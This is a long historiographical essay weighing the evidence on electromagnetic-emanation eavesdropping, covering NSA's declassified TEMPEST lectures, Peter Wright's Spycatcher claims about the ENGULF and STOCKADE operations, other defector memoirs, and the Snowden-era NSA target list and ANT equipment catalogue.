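The record is unclear even about when these texts were released. The Crypto Museum dates NSA's approval of Friedman's article to 29 September 2007 and gives the case number of the request. Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST* says that NSA declassified it on 29 April 2008. The trade magazine was probably following the news. A *Wired* story that month, reposted by the mailing list Information Security News, called the paper "newly-declassified", although it had been released seven months earlier. The magazine could easily have turned that vague phrase into a precise but wrong date.

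The date on the release itself is better evidence, since a journalist can only report a declassification after learning of it. The mistake matters little here because, by either date, the article had been secret for about 35 years and became public before NSA cut the same Moscow paragraph from Boak's lecture in December 2008.

A similar error on the cover sheet of the public Boak file, which many readers will see first, could mislead them more. The sheet dates both volumes to 1973, but the second is from July 1981. A reader who trusted the cover would conclude that computer screens could be read from hundreds of yards away by 1973, about eight years before the text describing this was written.

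Boak also made mistakes, or at least suspected that he had. He attributed the first policy on radiation to a letter from AFSA, NSA's predecessor, and dated it "Nov. 1953?". NSA had replaced AFSA in November 1952, so either the year or the name of the agency is wrong. Friedman kept the letter but dropped the date and the question mark, which makes his version read more smoothly but hides the uncertainty about the chronology.

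### Does official release steer historians?

Richard Aldrich, a British historian of intelligence, argued in *The Hidden Hand* (2001) that historians depend too comfortably on what governments choose to release. Officials select and sanitize the files before releasing them. Researchers then write about the subjects that have files, and the resulting history looks complete even though it isn't. For example, British official historians of the Second World War had to explain campaigns without saying that the Allies had been reading German ciphers, and other historians built on their accounts for decades.

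The defence of the NSA texts is that Boak and Friedman were writing for colleagues with clearances and did not expect the public to read them, so they had little reason to mislead it. Their candour supports this, since they included details a publicist would have kept from outsiders, such as the fish and chips and the fact that NSA's own reporting network ran without full protection against emanations. Boak plainly was not writing for journalists, of whom he said that "if we've done our job, we have reduced them to speculation".

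The reply answers the charge of deliberate deception better than the charge of selection, because a teacher can be honest with his students and still leave out much of the subject. People who write for internal readers also have their own motives. NSA's protectors had to win support from other departments, and Boak wrote that they got the State Department, the CIA and the armed services to buy expensive shielded rooms by "threats, pleas, 'proofs' and persuasion". Someone who spends years in such a campaign may come to overrate the danger. The evidence mostly suggests that Boak did not, since he told his students that an enemy had cheaper ways to get the same information.

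Outsiders asked for the Boak and Friedman texts, and a panel from several agencies overruled some of NSA's cuts to Boak, so NSA did not simply choose what to show the public. Aldrich's argument fits the GUNMAN history better, because NSA chose the subject, supplied the sources and published the history.

Even so, declassification can steer historians without anyone planning it. NSA's guide to the years 1945 to 1967 keeps details of intelligence sources and methods secret for 75 years, while NSA released Boak's account of American weaknesses after about 35. If reviewers apply both standards in good faith, historians will still get the defensive half of the story decades before the half about collection. They can correct for this by attributing the silence about American collection to the rules and the authors' jobs, and drawing no conclusion from it about how much collection took place.

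The public record is even thinner on the Soviet side. Boak complained in 1981 that NSA had not seen any unclassified Soviet document on cryptography, "not one word". He and Friedman knew of Soviet technique largely from objects that Americans had found in their own walls and ceilings. Americans also found the typewriters Maneki describes, so these histories mostly cover devices that were discovered.

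## Memoirs and defectors as witnesses

NSA's historians wrote about emanations almost entirely from the defender's side. Most writers who want an account by someone who did the collecting turn to *Spycatcher* (1987), the memoir of the former MI5 scientist Peter Wright. He gave targets, code names and years, but far more people have repeated his stories than have checked them. The book sold in the millions, partly because the British government tried to suppress it.

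### Wright, his grievance and his ghostwriter

Wright learned radio from his father, a Marconi engineer, and had little formal training in science. He worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service until 1955, when MI5 recruited him as its first scientific officer. In 1960 he became chairman of its Radio Operations Committee. In 1964 he moved to counter-espionage, where he chaired FLUENCY, a joint committee that searched MI5 and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, for Soviet agents. He was therefore in the right job during both ENGULF (1956) and STOCKADE (1960 to 1963). Even the history blog coldspur, which calls him a consummate liar in *‘To Catch A Spy’*, accepts that he was MI5's scientist and objects only to claims that he ran its counter-espionage.

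When MI5 hired Wright, it promised to make up the pension he had earned in 14 years with the Navy. When he retired in 1976 it refused, supposedly because nobody could transfer a pension to a service that did not officially exist. Robarge (2025), in a review of Tim Tate's *To Catch a Spy*, puts Wright's pension at 60 percent of what MI5 had promised. Wright moved to Tasmania to breed horses and ran short of money.

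People who have studied him disagree about how much this explains. Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, wrote in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993) that Wright mostly wanted revenge for the pension and hoped to save his stud farm. Tate, interviewed for SpyCast's *The Spycatcher Affair & MI5* (2024), accepted that Wright needed the money but thought he mainly wanted to expose Soviet agents whom MI5 had left alone. Neither motive gave him much reason to invent ENGULF or STOCKADE, since describing MI5's successes would do little to shame it. But his accounts of both operations make him look clever, and Cram listed "self-inflation" among the book's faults.

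Wright wrote *Spycatcher* with a ghostwriter, Paul Greengrass, then a television producer and now a film director, who had interviewed him for a programme broadcast in 1984. According to Cram, Wright could write only "the worst bureaucratic prose", so the book's lively scenes probably owe a good deal to Greengrass, who did not witness the events.

The book came out 31 years after ENGULF and at least 24 years after STOCKADE. By then Wright was living on the other side of the world, presumably without his files. Cram remembered him as a lecturer with an astonishing memory for obscure facts, but also wrote that by the trial in 1986 his memory was failing and he sometimes changed or embroidered his story. Both descriptions can be right, since the lectures presumably date from Wright's working years, but he wrote the book in the later period, when his memory was less reliable.

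### The technical claims

The Egyptian embassy in London enciphered its messages on a Hagelin machine, which scrambles text with a set of wheels. Each morning, the clerk turned the wheels by hand to new positions. In 1956, the year of the Suez crisis, Wright proposed putting a microphone in the room to record the clicks. By his account, telephone engineers got into the embassy by pretending to repair a fault, and the recordings revealed the positions of some of the wheels.

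Knowing the positions of even a few wheels helps a codebreaker greatly. The M-209, a Hagelin model, has six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, which can be combined in 26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850 ways. If the sound reveals the positions of the first three wheels, only 21 × 19 × 17 = 6,783 combinations remain. Codebreakers still have to work out other settings inside the machine, and the Egyptians may have used a different model, but a microphone could still have greatly shortened the search.

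NSA's 1972 article supports the principle in its account of ordinary bugs and cipher machines. Wright could not have taken the idea from the article, because NSA had not yet released it.

Wright's claims about the results are weaker. There is other evidence that GCHQ could read Egyptian communications in this period, and in September 1956 the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, wrote to thank its director for valuable material on the Middle East. But GCHQ might have read the messages by ordinary codebreaking, and Wright would have relied mostly on colleagues there to learn what it did with his recordings. He also claimed that one message, about Soviet military preparations, did as much as anything to make the Prime Minister, Anthony Eden, withdraw from Suez. Wright was in no position to know that, and American pressure on the pound is a much better documented reason.

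In STOCKADE, MI5 and GCHQ tapped the cable that carried the French embassy's enciphered telegrams. Wright wrote that the traffic carried a faint second signal, which was the original text leaking past the cipher machine. He said the British used it to read French messages for nearly three years, while Britain was trying to join the Common Market.

This closely resembles the leak into a transmitter's signal that Boak described in an NSA lecture that stayed secret until 21 years after *Spycatcher* was published. Any telephone engineer knew that signals leak from one wire to another, so Wright could have invented the story without inside knowledge. Still, the match is good evidence that he understood how real cipher machines fail, though it isn't evidence about the French embassy's machine in particular.

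Wright also admitted that STOCKADE achieved little, because President de Gaulle vetoed Britain's application anyway. If Wright had only been boasting, he would have been tempted to leave that out.

His third operation, RAFTER, which the Crypto Museum dates to 1958, targeted radio receivers. Most receivers contain a small oscillator that runs at a fixed distance from the frequency the owner is listening to, and a little of its signal escapes through the antenna. If that distance is 455 kilohertz, a common value, an oscillator detected at 7,455 kilohertz means that somebody nearby is listening on 7,000. MI5 used this to look for Soviet agents taking down instructions from Moscow. RAFTER revealed which station a person was listening to, not the text of any message, so it is a borderline case of emanation collection. There is no doubt that receivers emit detectable signals. In 1943 the German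 navy withdrew a radar-warning receiver from its submarines after learning that the set radiated a signal of its own.

His account of the Great Seal bug mixes first-hand experience with hearsay. He said he spent ten weeks working out how the bug operated and then developed a British version, SATYR. That may well be true. He also said the Americans had been unable to explain the bug, but the FBI's 1952 report contradicts this. The Crypto Museum suggests that the Americans kept their knowledge from him, in which case he was honestly mistaken. The CIA was running its own research on the bug in the Netherlands at the time, without his knowledge.

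The table grades each claim separately. "Took part" means that Wright said he took part while working in a job he is known to have held.

| Claim | How Wright knew | Technically plausible | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| He worked out how the Great Seal bug operated | Took part | Yes | For the way the bug worked, but not for his role |
| The Americans could not explain the bug | Hearsay | Unlikely, given the FBI's skill | None; the FBI's report contradicts it |
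| ENGULF: sound revealed wheel positions | Took part | Yes | For the principle, from NSA |
| ENGULF: GCHQ read Egyptian messages as a result | Partly hearsay | Yes | For the reading, but not for the role of the microphone |
| ENGULF: a message helped to make Eden withdraw | Guesswork | Not a technical claim | None found |
| RAFTER: leakage showed what a receiver was tuned to | Took part | Yes, and easy to demonstrate | For the principle |
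| STOCKADE: the original text leaked onto the French cable | Took part | Yes | For a closely related effect, from Boak |
| STOCKADE: the British read French messages for nearly three years | Partly hearsay | Yes, if the French kept the same equipment | None found |

Wright's claims are most reliable when he describes a physical effect he said he had worked on himself, and less reliable when he describes what GCHQ made of it, what ministers did with the result, or what a foreign service knew. ENGULF and STOCKADE probably happened roughly as he described, but that judgement depends on his job and on the physics, because nobody has produced a second witness or a document.

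### Whether the mole accusations discredit the rest

Wright became convinced that the Soviet Union had an agent at the top of MI5. He settled on Sir Roger Hollis, its head from 1956 to 1965, after a long investigation that also covered Hollis's deputy, Graham Mitchell. The evidence has gone against Wright. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for the British, cleared both men, and Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB head of counter-intelligence, told Cram in 1992 that neither had worked for the KGB. Tate partly supports Wright, telling SpyCast that his evidence of widespread Soviet penetration was "more convincing than not", though coldspur replies that Tate took too much of that evidence from Wright himself.

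A witness who is badly wrong about moles can still be right about eavesdropping. Wright inferred that a mole existed from scattered clues, many of them decades old, but he said he had heard the Egyptian machine's clicks in a recording. Michał Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected to the West, is an extreme example of an uneven witness. He came to believe he was the last of the Romanovs, yet MI5 used information he had given to catch real Soviet agents.

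This defence works if Wright was merely obsessed. It is less convincing if he made things up, and several people have accused him of that. Christopher Andrew, MI5's official historian, cited an internal MI5 report of 1988 that listed Wright's fabrications. As coldspur complains, Andrew's footnote gives only "Security Service Archives", so nobody outside MI5 can read the report. MI5 also wrote it soon after Wright had humiliated it in court. But Cyril Mills, an MI5 officer with a reputation for discretion, also complained that *Spycatcher* misrepresented his part in watching the Soviet embassy, and an internal inquiry later agreed with him. His complaint matters more here than the Hollis affair because it concerns surveillance, Wright's own field.

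In July 1981, before the book came out, government lawyers told the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, in a memorandum that Wright had not been among those who said during the investigation that they thought Hollis was guilty. If that is correct, he either hid his opinion at the time or hardened it later. The memorandum, which the National Archives has put online, is also imperfect evidence, since its writer mistakenly thought Wright's pension dispute was about service in the Army.

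Wright's numbers deserve particular suspicion. He wrote that about thirty MI5 officers had plotted against the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson. He later retreated from this claim in a television interview, and according to coldspur he admitted that only he and one colleague had held the suspicions behind it. He could also have exaggerated how long the French telegrams were read, turning a few good months into nearly three years.

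Wright's case for a mole also depended on the quality of his technical work. He testified in a closed session of the Australian trial that every technical operation MI5 mounted against the Soviets in Britain during that period had failed. He concluded that someone was warning them, and Canadian Book Review Annual's *Spycatcher* traces the first "worm of doubt" to page 65 of the book. If his equipment was poor, however, the failures could be explained without a traitor. coldspur similarly objects that MI5 should first have looked for ordinary reasons for the failures. Wright therefore had an interest in presenting himself as an excellent technician, and successes against the Egyptians and the French helped him do so.

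coldspur has challenged him on signals intelligence as well. *HASP*, an earlier post on the same blog, disputes his testimony about wartime Soviet radio traffic and the agent known as Sonia. This was a technical subject, but Wright had approached it while looking for traitors.

So some of the doubt carries over to his figures and to his claims about his own importance and what other people did or thought. It applies much less to his explanations of how signals leak, which any engineer can check without trusting him.

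Neither of the CIA's reviewers assessed the emanation claims. Cram found the book "filled with errors, exaggerations, bogus ideas", yet he ranked it among the outstanding works on intelligence of the previous thirty years and told professionals to read it. He valued its facts as well as its bombast. But he did not mention ENGULF or STOCKADE, and he had spent his career in the CIA's operations directorate rather than in signals intelligence.

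Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, described Wright as a gifted but prideful technologist who retired in a "highly conspiratorial frame of mind". He criticised Tate for too often using Wright's memoir as his only direct source on MI5's activities. But in the same review he repeated as fact that the Great Seal bug had baffled American scientists, even though the first of the FBI's papers on the bug had come out more than ten years earlier.

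### The argument from the ban

coldspur notes that the harder ministers tried to ban Wright's book, the more people believed him. Many people thought the government would not have fought so hard to suppress lies.

But the government invoked a duty of confidence that covered false statements as well as true ones, so it would have made the same case against a fabricated book. At about the same time, it was trying to stop another insider's memoir, Joan Miller's *One Girl's War*.

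A government's decision to sue to ban a memoir is weak evidence that the memoir is accurate. Suppose a reader initially thinks the book is as likely to be accurate as not. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the government would sue over 95 percent of accurate memoirs and 90 percent of inaccurate ones. Once the government sues, the chance that the book is accurate is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, barely higher than before. The lawsuit would be strong evidence only if the government usually left inaccurate memoirs alone.

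An earlier book also suggests that the government cared more about who disclosed the material than about what it contained. *Their Trade Is Treachery*, published by the journalist Chapman Pincher in 1981, contained much of the material that later appeared in *Spycatcher*, and the government let it go on sale. The main difference was that Pincher had never worked for MI5. The comparison is imperfect, because ministers had other reasons to leave Pincher alone. Files released in 2023 show that in June 1980 the Cabinet Secretary, Robert Armstrong, had suggested using him to break the Hollis story gently.

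Some accounts say that the government admitted in court that the book was true. Anderson explains that the government's lawyers invited the court to assume this for the purposes of the case. coldspur doubts that there was any such admission and could find no good source for one. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a lawyer can argue that Wright must keep silent even if every word is true, and so avoid producing secret documents to show which words are false. Outsiders can't treat that assumption as evidence about ENGULF.

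The judges did not settle whether a microphone had recorded an Egyptian cipher machine either, because none of their rulings required a finding on it. In March 1987 Justice Powell ruled against the government, largely because much of the information was already public. The following year the Law Lords condemned Wright's "heinous treachery" and upheld the duty of confidence, but they allowed newspapers to report the book because copies were widely available.

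The litigation confirms that Wright was a real insider, since the government could hardly have claimed that he owed it a duty of confidence if it had never trusted him with secrets. The files released since deal mostly with how ministers and officials handled Wright, Pincher and the press. The Cabinet Office still withholds 32 files on the case, and MI5 has not released the reports of the FLUENCY committee. Those papers might show how far officials thought Wright was lying, but technical records of ENGULF and STOCKADE, if they survive, are more likely to be in the MI5 and GCHQ archives.

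### Sheymov and Frost

Victor Sheymov worked in the part of the KGB that protected its encrypted communications. The CIA smuggled him and his family out of Moscow in 1980, and he published a memoir, *Tower of Secrets*, in 1993. He could report first-hand what Soviet security officers feared and how they guarded against it. He is a weaker witness on what the KGB collected from others, because a different directorate did the collecting and the KGB did not encourage officers to discuss their work with other departments. His position resembled Boak's at NSA.

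The CIA could check what Sheymov told it against secret information from elsewhere, but readers of his memoir cannot. Like Wright, he had a quarrel over money. He said the CIA had promised him far more than it paid, and he pursued the claim for years before they settled. Unlike most retired officials, defectors depend on what they know for their standing in a new country, and they eventually run out of things to tell. coldspur thinks Goleniewski turned to fantasy once he had no more intelligence to give. Sheymov's memoir came out 13 years after he defected, so what he told his first interviewers would be better evidence, if the CIA released it.

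Mike Frost worked for the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and wrote *Spyworld* (1994) with the journalist Michel Gratton. *Spyworld* describes how Frost and his colleagues set up secret listening posts inside Canadian embassies. These posts mainly picked up ordinary radio and telephone transmissions, so most of his evidence is not about compromising emanations. It is still relevant because passive collection needs a safe place close to the target, and an embassy in a foreign capital provides one.

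Documents leaked in 2013 support Frost's account of the listening posts. They describe similar posts in the embassies of the United States and its allies, and they do not derive from his book. Wright's operations lack such support. Frost's most famous story is much weaker. He said that in 1983 the Canadians listened to two British ministers at the request of Thatcher, who doubted their loyalty. By his own account, a superior went to London to do it, so Frost knew of the operation and her reasons only secondhand.

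Sheymov and Frost, like Wright, were more reliable on their own daily work than on other people's. None of the three gives a recent, first-hand description of a state reading a computer's emanations. Sheymov left the KGB in 1980, Wright retired in 1976, and Frost mostly described a different kind of interception.

### How one witness comes to look like several

Nearly all the accounts of ENGULF in encyclopedias, museum pages, book reviews and engineering papers lead back to Wright. The operation looks like one of the best attested in the field because so many sources describe it.

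Several sources repeat Wright's story, but he is the only witness behind them. The Crypto Museum's page on Wright lists five references: his memoir *Spycatcher*, a television interview with him, an obituary, and two Wikipedia articles, one about him and one about the book. Anderson mentions ENGULF and STOCKADE as fact in a review of Tate's book. Tate often relied on *Spycatcher* for what MI5 did, as Robarge complained, and coldspur repeatedly checked Tate's endnotes and found only a page number from the memoir.

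Researchers on side channels have made Wright's account look stronger still. *Side-Channel Attacks*, a widely cited 2005 survey by Zhou and Feng, presented the Egyptian story as the first official information about such attacks, dated it to 1965 and described Wright as a GCHQ scientist. The story comes from *Spycatcher*, a memoir that the British government tried to ban, so it is not official information. Wright worked for MI5, and the correct year is 1956, so someone had evidently swapped the last two digits. The wrong date helps show where later writers got the story, because an author who gives the year as 1965 has almost certainly copied it from another paper without consulting *Spycatcher*.

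Pincher's book could mislead readers in a different way. In the early 1980s, they did not know that Wright was its main source. When *Spycatcher* appeared and agreed with it on Hollis, readers could easily have thought that a journalist and an insider had reached the same conclusion independently. Only the Australian trial made it public that Wright had supplied the material for both books. In intelligence history, where sources are often anonymous, two accounts that agree may come from the same person, and a reader may have no way of knowing.

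Some stories don't lead back to a witness. *Eavesdropping On the Electromagnetic Emanations of Digital Equipment* is a 1993 legal paper that describes itself as a rough draft. According to a footnote, NSA stopped Wang Laboratories, a computer company, from giving a presentation on protected equipment by classifying the contents of the speech and threatening to prosecute the speaker. The author wrote "[cite coming]" in place of a source.

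The story is believable, because NSA did classify a great deal about emanations and a company that made protected equipment for the government would have had to obey. But the footnote gives no date, place or name for the speaker, so nobody can look it up. In the same footnote, the author mistakes TEMPEST, which is only a cover name, for an acronym of "Transient Electromagnetic Pulse Emanation Standard", and may have been careless about Wang too.

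The web page that carries the legal paper also shows how a guess can come to be stated as fact. The paper's author stated that an eavesdropper could reconstruct a computer screen from up to a kilometre away, but the footnote to that statement is mostly about how to tell apart screens in the same room. In a guide to shielding that follows on the same page, Grady Ward wrote only that people speculated about such a distance. Neither writer reported a measurement. Anyone who quotes only the paper will therefore present as an established capability what Ward described as speculation.

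## What leaked documents add

Two NSA papers that reached the press in 2013 come closer than any memoir to a recent, first-hand record of emanation collection. One lists spying operations against diplomatic missions, and the other is a catalogue of equipment. NSA staff wrote them for colleagues who were labelling intercepts or ordering devices at the time, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. Because no official reviewer removed passages before they leaked, they cover American collection against other governments, which the declassified histories mostly lack.

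Leaks are also selective, since they contain only what the leaker could access and editors chose to publish. Working papers are terse because their readers already know the background, and catalogues are written partly to promote the products they list.

### Fifty operations against diplomats

The list came from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. The longest public copy, NSA's *Close Access SIGADS*, is dated 10 September 2010. A SIGAD is a label for the source of intercepted material, and "close access" means that collectors work near the target or plant something in it. Each row gives a target, city, cover name and type of collection.

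This copy has 50 rows covering 25 offices of 16 governments and the European Union, all in Washington or New York. The most common type is HIGHLANDS, or collection from implants, with 19 rows. LIFESAVER, the copying of hard drives, has 12 rows, as does VAGRANT, which the list defines as "Collection of Computer Screens". MAGNETIC, the "Sensor Collection of Magnetic Emanations", has two rows, for the Indian and Japanese missions to the United Nations. DROPMIRE has one, for the EU embassy in Washington. The remaining four rows are for implants in office networks and for telephone exchanges.

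The definition of VAGRANT doesn't explain how NSA copied the screens, which ordinary spyware can also do. But the catalogue describes VAGRANT signals as ones an operator picks up with a radar or a radio receiver. Therefore, 15 of the 50 rows (30 percent) concern emanations or illumination. Boak had called American interest a "modest trend" some forty years earlier.

The list includes targets that NSA had dropped or would soon drop, which readers can easily miss. A note at the top explains that an asterisk marks these targets, and 31 of the 50 rows have one, including ten of the twelve VAGRANT rows and both MAGNETIC rows. Only three of the fifteen emanation rows describe operations that were continuing with no planned end: the screens at the Brazilian and French missions to the UN, and DROPMIRE at the EU embassy. The list gives no reason for dropping targets. The note refers readers to an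 office that could tell them about "authorities status", so lapsed legal permission may explain some of the decisions.

Ten of the twelve offices with a VAGRANT row also have a HIGHLANDS row, as do the offices with MAGNETIC and DROPMIRE. NSA thus mostly collected emanations from places where it also had implants, and did not reserve the technique for targets it could not get into. The list doesn't show which method came first, or whether both were used on the same machines. Perhaps the implants were on networked computers and the emanations came from the screens of isolated ones.

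A row in the list shows that NSA had assigned a label to an operation, but not that the operation produced anything. IBTimes UK quoted *The Hindu*'s observation that the document gives neither the date and method of planting nor the amount of data taken from Indian offices. The Indian government's answer to parliament, Lok Sabha's *Espionage on Indian Missions* (2013), did not supply these details. In it, the foreign minister said that the government was aware of the media reports and had expressed concern. That answer derives from the same leak, so it does not corroborate the document.

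### What the editors removed

The press published NSA's list in pieces. In June 2013 MacAskill and Borger reported 38 targets, including Turkey and "sensitive Middle Eastern countries", according to Dawn's reprint of their *Guardian* article. In October *Le Monde* published a copy with only the four French rows. In December the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* published one with the two Italian rows and the word "redacted" in place of others.

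The longest copy came out on 13 May 2014, according to ACLU's *Close Access SIGADS* (2014). The journalist Glenn Greenwald published his book *No Place to Hide* that day, along with an archive of new Snowden documents. This copy has no Turkish or Middle Eastern missions and lists about a dozen fewer targets than the *Guardian* counted. Somebody evidently removed those targets, presumably because spying on them seemed easier to justify or more harmful to expose. A reader who has only this copy would wrongly conclude that NSA used these methods mainly against friendly or neutral states.

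The 2014 copy of NSA's list is the longest, but it lacks a line for another designator, US-3138, that appears in *L'Espresso*'s version. It also has a heading for overseas operations with nothing under it, and it defines OCEAN, an optical method of reading screens, although no row uses the term. NSA may have used OCEAN abroad or against one of the missing targets, or it may have kept the definition after it stopped using the method.

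The reporting and the list agree where they overlap. The *Guardian* article described three operations against the EU embassy, two with implants and one with antennas, and the list's rows for the embassy show HIGHLANDS, DROPMIRE and a network implant. Others made small errors when repeating the material. Schneier's transcription of the definitions has "LIFESAFER" for LIFESAVER, and IBTimes UK correctly described VAGRANT as collecting screens but said in the next sentence that it collected from bugs.

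### The picture of the fax

The best evidence in the leaks that collection worked is a noisy image on the 2007 slide about DROPMIRE, which the *Guardian* printed. *Eavesdropping a fax machine* (2013), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, analysed the image the day it appeared. The post's author had eavesdropped on office equipment in many experiments and recognised the type of picture at once.

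A laser printer, or a fax machine built around one, draws a page line by line by switching a laser on and off. Each switch emits a brief radio pulse, which appears as a bright dot in the eavesdropper's picture. The laser switches when it crosses the upright stroke of an E, and the dots from successive lines form a bright vertical edge. It doesn't switch along a horizontal stroke, so no dots appear there. In the NSA image, the letters "EC NCN" have bright vertical edges and almost no horizontal ones. The researcher simulated the process on the same letters and got a similar result.

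The noise in the image suggests that NSA was reading an accidental signal, because a transmitter hidden inside the machine could have sent a clean digital copy of the page. The text also leans backwards, as it does when the eavesdropper's timing is slightly off, and NSA had not corrected the slant.

The slide nevertheless calls DROPMIRE "implanted", and the researcher suggested several ways to reconcile an implant with such a noisy picture. NSA might have tampered with the machine to make it leak more, hidden a relay nearby, or aimed a radio beam at it. Without such help, the signal would be hard to receive more than a few tens of metres away unless the antenna was extraordinary. The researcher knew only what was in the newspaper and made clear in the post that these were guesses.

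The image is good evidence that NSA could read a machine of this kind. It is weaker evidence that NSA read the embassy's own messages, because the picture could have come from a test on the same model. The list does show that DROPMIRE was still in use against the embassy three years later.

### The catalogue, sheet by sheet

In late December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published product sheets from ANT, an NSA division that made equipment for the agency's hackers. The magazine's *Shopping for Spy Gear* described the source as "a document viewed by SPIEGEL resembling a product catalog", and its *NSA's Secret Toolbox* (2014) offered "excerpts" from it. Most of the sheets are for software and hardware that break into firewalls, computers and phones, but seven concern radar and retro-reflectors.

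The NSA catalogue *ANT Product Data* is usually dated 2008, but three of the seven sheets are dated April 2009.

| Product | Date of sheet | Purpose | Unit price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTX4000 | 8 July 2008 | Portable radar that illuminates a target | None given | Operational, near the end of its service life |
| PHOTOANGLO | 24 July 2008 | Replacement for CTX4000, a joint project with GCHQ | $40,000 (planned) | In development |
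| NIGHTWATCH | 24 July 2008 | Computer that rebuilds the picture on a screen | None given | At the end of its service life |
| RAGEMASTER | 24 July 2008 | Retro-reflector hidden in a monitor cable | $30 | Operational, made as needed |
| SURLYSPAWN | 7 April 2009 | Retro-reflector for keystrokes | $30 | Processing still in development |
| LOUDAUTO | 7 April 2009 | Retro-reflector for speech in a room | $30 | Processing still in development |
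| TAWDRYYARD | 7 April 2009 | Beacon that helps operators find a RAGEMASTER | $30 | Processing still in development |

PHOTOANGLO's price is illegible in the ACLU's scan, so this report takes it from Schneier's transcription (2014, *PHOTOANGLO*). His transcription of the entry for the monitor device (2014, *RAGEMASTER*) matches the scan.

To recover weak signals, NSA's NIGHTWATCH could average up to 65,536 successive pictures of the same screen. The text is identical in every picture and the noise is random, so averaging N pictures reduces the noise by a factor of √N, or 256 for the full 65,536. At 60 pictures a second, the full average takes about 18 minutes. A page too faint to make out in any single picture could therefore become readable if the user left it on the screen long enough. NIGHTWATCH accepted signals from an ordinary receiver as well as from the radars, so some VAGRANT collection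 may have been passive.

### What a product sheet proves

If the catalogue is genuine, by July 2008 NSA had a working radar for this purpose, a working retro-reflector for monitors and a computer to process the results. Two of the three were old enough to need replacing, so the technique must have been in use for some years. The evidence is weaker for the keyboard device. According to the text Schneier transcribed in *SURLYSPAWN*, it could gather keystrokes without software on the target, and someone had to touch the machine only once. But NSA had not finished developing the processing in April 2009, and no later document shows whether it did.

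The sheets for planned products are least reliable about dates. According to the CTX4000 sheet, PHOTOANGLO was to replace it from September 2008. The PHOTOANGLO sheet, written sixteen days later, puts the first operational use in the first quarter of the 2009 fiscal year, which began in October 2008. Either the schedule had already slipped or the two writers had not checked their dates with each other.

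The $30 price, which has attracted a lot of attention, leaves out other costs of an operation, including the design work, the radar and the people who had to get the device into a guarded building. The catalogue's prices are probably what another NSA office paid for one more copy, since much of the software is priced at $0 although its development must have been expensive.

None of the seven sheets names a target, counts operations or reports a success. The catalogue does give the deployment status of some other tools, describing one firewall implant as "widely deployed" and a phone implant as released but not yet deployed. It lists RAGEMASTER only as "operational". The best hint that NSA had planted any RAGEMASTER units is on TAWDRYYARD's sheet, which says TAWDRYYARD is typically used to find "deployed RAGEMASTER units".

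Together, the list and the catalogue make it very likely that NSA used this family of equipment against diplomats in Washington and New York, a stronger conclusion than either supports alone. The catalogue sheet for CTX4000 gives VAGRANT and DROPMIRE as the device's main uses, and the list assigns those methods to thirteen operations at named missions. The documents do not show whether any particular embassy had a RAGEMASTER in its cables.

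For servers, the catalogue offers implants that NSA could load remotely or install by intercepting a machine on its way to the buyer, but no product for collecting emanations. That fits the Congressional Research Service's view that emanations are a specialist's tool, though other NSA offices may have had equipment that ANT did not offer.

### Who leaked the catalogue

Nobody has publicly established that the catalogue came from Snowden, as many people assume, and the evidence is against it. The journalist James Bamford, who had unrestricted access to Snowden's documents, searched them for the catalogue and found no reference to it. Schneier, in *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, attributed the catalogue to a second leaker who was also the source of the story that NSA had targeted the German chancellor Angela Merkel. He guessed that this person was an NSA employee or contractor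 in Germany, or a German intelligence officer with access to NSA papers. The sheets are marked for release only to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which makes a German officer a little less likely.

Because the leaker is unknown, readers cannot examine that person's access and motives as they can Wright's. The leaker may have withheld some sheets or never had them. NSA declined to comment on the publication.

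The catalogue's authenticity gained support in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released NSA attack software. Fortune (2016) reported that the code seemed to date from 2013, and that *Der Spiegel* had described such exploits years earlier but nobody had published the software. The security researcher Matt Suiche pointed out that names in the release matched those in the catalogue. Working attacks on commercial firewalls are much harder to fake than the names, which a hoaxer could have copied. The match directly supports only the firewall sheets. It supports the radar sheets indirectly, because they have the same layout and markings and came from the same leak.

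### Rebuilding the retro-reflectors

Engineers could also test the catalogue by trying to build what it described. In Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools*, Michael Ossmann, who designs radio equipment, said that radio hackers "already knew how to build most of this stuff". The retro-reflectors were the exception. They relied on a principle familiar from shop anti-theft tags and door passes, but he wondered why he had never seen anyone use it this way.

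In 2014 Ossmann built working equivalents of the monitor and keyboard devices and read them with a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its processing in a computer. Schneier's *Building Retro Reflectors* quoted a report that this took a lot of trial and error but that the finished bugs were remarkably simple. Hackaday (2014) described separate work by a hobbyist known as GBPPR2, who had made a version of LOUDAUTO and was also working on RAGEMASTER.

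These results confirm that the devices can work and that $30 is a believable price for one. They also show that a small team without secret knowledge could reproduce a state's tool within months of learning it existed. Foreign services with far more money could presumably do the same after December 2013, if they had not already.

The rebuilders did not show that NSA had used the devices. They also could not authenticate the document, because a forger skilled in radio engineering could have described devices that work. A bench demonstration does not establish the range in a real building, and RAGEMASTER's sheet gives no range. The only relevant figure is on the sheet for its beacon, which says operators could find the beacon "quite easily" within 50 feet of the radar.

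### What the leaks leave out

The newest of these documents is from September 2010. RAGEMASTER worked on analogue VGA cables, which digital connections have since largely replaced. Readers of Schneier's blog were already asking in early 2014 what NSA did about digital video, and no public document contains the answer.

Snowden's access may have limited what he could reveal. Another NSA document lists a compartment called OPALESCE, which further restricts access to information about close-access operations. The published copies of the 2010 list have no OPALESCE marking, so people outside the compartment could probably read it. The files on how each operation went may have been kept inside the compartment.

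The press has also published only part of what Snowden took. Cryptome (2013), which kept a running tally, at one point estimated the share at less than 1 percent of at least 250,000 pages. Newspapers and websites have since released hundreds more pages, so the share has grown, but outsiders do not know the total. Parsons, in *NSA Summaries*, notes that some documents stayed unpublished on national security grounds. His index includes a paper, released in 2016, on NSA's close-access programme, but its title is about exploiting networks, and the papers listed near it are about Wi-Fi.

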